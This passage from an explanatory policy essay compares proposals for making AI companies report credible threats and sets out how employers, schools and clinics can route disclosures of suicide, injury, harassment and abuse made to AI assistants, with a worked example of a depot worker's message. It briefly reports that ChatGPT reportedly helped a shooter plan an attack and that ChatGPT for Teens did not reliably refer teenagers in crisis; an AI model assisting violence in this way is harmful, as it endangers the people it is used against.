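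The duty would most affect what a chatbot does when a child confides in it. ARI thinks that, under such a law, OpenAI would probably have found before release that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to help. But the proposal is about children's safety, so it would do little if a man told a chatbot that he was going to shoot his adult brother.

### Where the proposals part

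| Proposal | Who judges whether a threat is credible | Main cost of over-reporting | Who answers for a missed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold (Eby) | The company, using a test set by law | Police time and visits to harmless people | The company, if it broke the rule |
| Tipline or triage body (Van Dort, Bélisle-Pipon) | Independent experts | Experts' time, and more private chats leaving the company | The company if it did not report; unclear if the experts dismissed the report |
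| Voluntary standards (Diab) | The company, with expert advice | Lower, because no penalty pushes companies to report | Nobody, under the standards themselves |
| Published standards (Geist) | The company, under its published policy | Also lower, for the same reason | The company, to public opinion |
| Duty of care to minors (ARI) | The company first, then a court | Depends on whether courts read the duty to include reporting | The company, in court |

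The entries on liability are partly inference, because most of the proposals say little about it. Eby's threshold would protect a company that reports someone. It might also help a company that applied the legal test carefully but wrongly decided not to report, which would weaken the victims' families' claim. L'Écho de Laval's *Tumbler Ridge* reported that in September Sharma also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make people and companies more clearly responsible for what AI does. She was responding to reports that ChatGPT had helped Van Rootselaar plan, which is a separate issue from failing to call the police.

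A workable law would probably combine several of these ideas. The duty to report should begin after an employee has reviewed the conversation, as in Lior's narrow proposal, because a flag alone is wrong too often. It should cover threats of death or serious injury that are either imminent or backed by concrete preparations, as Cheon and colleagues suggest. Reports could go to a triage body. But if an attack might be hours away, as in the Florida woman's messages to Claude, the company should call the police itself, because a panel of experts would be too slow.

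The law would also need to protect reasonable decisions not to report, because companies that risk a penalty only for failing to report will report too much. It would need to require companies to review serious flags, or they could avoid reporting by reviewing fewer of them. Published totals should include the cases that staff reviewed and decided not to refer.

Such a law might still not have applied to Van Rootselaar in June 2025, and widening it to cover her would also cover far more users who are harmless.

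### What a deployer can do now

Employers, schools and clinics don't need to wait for any of these laws, because most of their own duties already exist. No agency appears to have published a procedure for disclosures to AI assistants, so the steps here adapt rules written for disclosures to people.

1. Decide whether the assistant is a reporting channel, and say so before anyone confides in it. OSHA already requires employers to tell staff how to report an injury. By inference, the notice belongs on the first screen, and an assistant that isn't a channel should still recognise a disclosure and offer a named person and a phone number.

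2. Sort disclosures by type. The law supplies most of the categories, such as injury, harassment, child abuse and threats. It is an inference that the software should put a message in every category it might fit and leave the fine distinctions to a person. A bot that has to choose one label may file an amputation as a cut.

3. Name the person who receives each type, a deputy, and the time allowed. The EEOC's 2024 guidance, now withdrawn, called for a route that avoids the harasser. The system should therefore check whether the message names the person about to receive it.

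4. Share the minimum. HIPAA and FERPA limit what clinics and schools may pass on, even in an emergency. For employers, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires medical information obtained through health questions or examinations to stay in confidential files, apart from ordinary personnel records. Sending each recipient an extract instead of the whole transcript is an inference from these rules.

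5. Tell the user what will happen. Telehealth clinicians explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, and the same explanation suits an assistant. After a disclosure the user should learn who will read it and when to expect a call, unless telling her would put someone in danger. The assistant should never claim to have passed a message on unless the system has confirmed delivery.

6. Keep records of what arrived, who read it, what they decided and why. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that states require audit trails of the risks a chatbot detects and how the system responds. Employers must keep OSHA injury logs for five years. Federal rules also require them to keep most personnel records for at least a year, and everything relevant to a discrimination charge until the case ends.

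7. Divide the tasks with the vendor by contract. HIPAA requires clinics to have a written agreement with a vendor that handles patient records, and a school that shares records with a vendor under FERPA's school-official exception must keep direct control over how it uses them. For an employer this step is mostly inference. The contract should settle whether the vendor's staff read flagged chats, how quickly they pass them on, and whether they will tell the employer if they call the police. An employer should not assume that the provider will alert anyone. OpenAI, for example, turns off trusted contacts in business workspaces.

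8. Test the route with staged disclosures. No official guidance requires this, but in an afternoon a deployer can run the kind of test that exposed the missing parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens. The test should include nights and weekends, spelling mistakes, other languages and a harasser who is also the usual recipient.

An American employer might set up the routes as follows. Only the times marked as law are legal deadlines.

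| Disclosure | First person to receive it | Time allowed | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Trained person on call | One hour, after an immediate reply from the assistant | Inference; OpenAI aims for an hour when reviewing trusted-contact alerts |
| Threat to a colleague | Security or safety lead on call | At once; 911 if an attack may be near | Inference from the general duty clause |
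| Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Safety officer on call | At once, then OSHA within 8 hours of a death or 24 hours of the others | Law |
| Other recordable injury | Safety officer | Next working day; log entry within seven calendar days | Log entry: law; first reading: inference |
| Harassment | HR officer outside the accused person's line of management | Next working day | Inference; the law requires prompt action |
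| Suspected child abuse | A trained member of staff, who must report if the law covers that job | At once; in California, a written report within 36 hours | Law, for mandated reporters |

A firm with 12 employees can't keep three people on call. It would do better to say plainly that nobody reads the assistant's messages at night and to have the assistant offer 988 and an emergency number. This won't remove the firm's duties once somebody reads the log.

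### One message, three disclosures

Suppose a parcel depot worker types this into her employer's general assistant at 23:40 on a Thursday: "Needed four stitches Tuesday, hand went in the conveyor. Mark grabbed me from behind again and I slipped. Some nights I think about killing myself. Can you write something to get me next week off?" Her employer has told staff they can report problems through the assistant.

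The assistant should address the thoughts of suicide first, although employment law covers them least. No federal rule sets a procedure for an employer whose worker mentions suicide, and California's chatbot law exempts assistants like this one. The assistant should ask whether she is thinking of killing herself tonight, as a crisis counsellor would, and offer her the 988 crisis line. It should tell her that a trained colleague other than her manager will ring within the hour. If she doesn't want the call, it should ask what worries her about it.

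The colleague who calls her finds out how much danger she is in. If she has no plan to act, they might agree on how she will get through the night and arrange for her to speak to a counsellor in the morning. If she has already taken pills, or intends to act now and refuses all help, the colleague should call 911. The employer has her home address, though she may be somewhere else.

She may not answer, as most people didn't when Sona's clinicians called. She wrote "some nights", so an unanswered call alone is weak evidence of an emergency, and the colleague could text her, message her through the assistant and call again. Calling her emergency contact would reveal something private to someone who may be part of the problem, so it makes sense only if she has agreed to it or there are other signs of immediate danger. These decisions require judgement, so an employer should have a clinician help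 write the instructions before anyone needs them.

An HR officer reads the part about Mark on Friday morning, so the employer now knows about it. The word "again" suggests this was not the first time, so the officer should speak to the woman soon and check whether she and Mark share a shift that day. If they do, the officer should move Mark, because moving the person who complained could look like punishment. The woman asked only for a week off, but the employer can't treat that as a reason to do nothing about Mark.

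The injury is the easiest part to deal with and has the firmest deadline. Stitches count as more than first aid, so the injury belongs in the log. Counting from her message, the entry is due by the following Thursday, or by Tuesday if a supervisor heard about the accident the day it happened. Nothing she wrote requires a report to OSHA, but the safety officer should ask whether the hospital admitted her and whether she lost any part of a finger. He should also have someone inspect the conveyor before the next shift, since a slip should not put a hand inside it.

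Under Part 1904, the employer must leave her name off the log entry if Mark's grab was a sexual assault. Her suicidal thoughts don't belong in the log unless she chooses to supply a qualified clinician's opinion that she has a work-related mental illness.

So the safety officer receives the details of the accident, including that a colleague grabbed her, and HR receives those and Mark's name. Only the colleague on call receives the sentence about suicide. This protects her privacy, but an HR officer who doesn't know how she is feeling might call her into a hard interview on Friday afternoon. The colleague on call can ask her permission to tell HR, without giving the reason, that she needs support before any interview. Whoever approves her leave needs only the dates. If HR learns about the suicidal thoughts, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids the employer from dismissing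 her just because she has a mental-health condition.

Before she closes the window, the assistant should tell her who will contact her about each matter and when. It should also explain that HR can't keep Mark's behaviour secret but will tell only those who need to know. Then it should write the leave request she asked for.

An assistant set up only for rotas and leave might well have written only the request. The employer can test this by sending the same message at two on a Sunday morning, with Mark listed as the HR contact. The route works if all three parts reach the right people in time and none reaches Mark.
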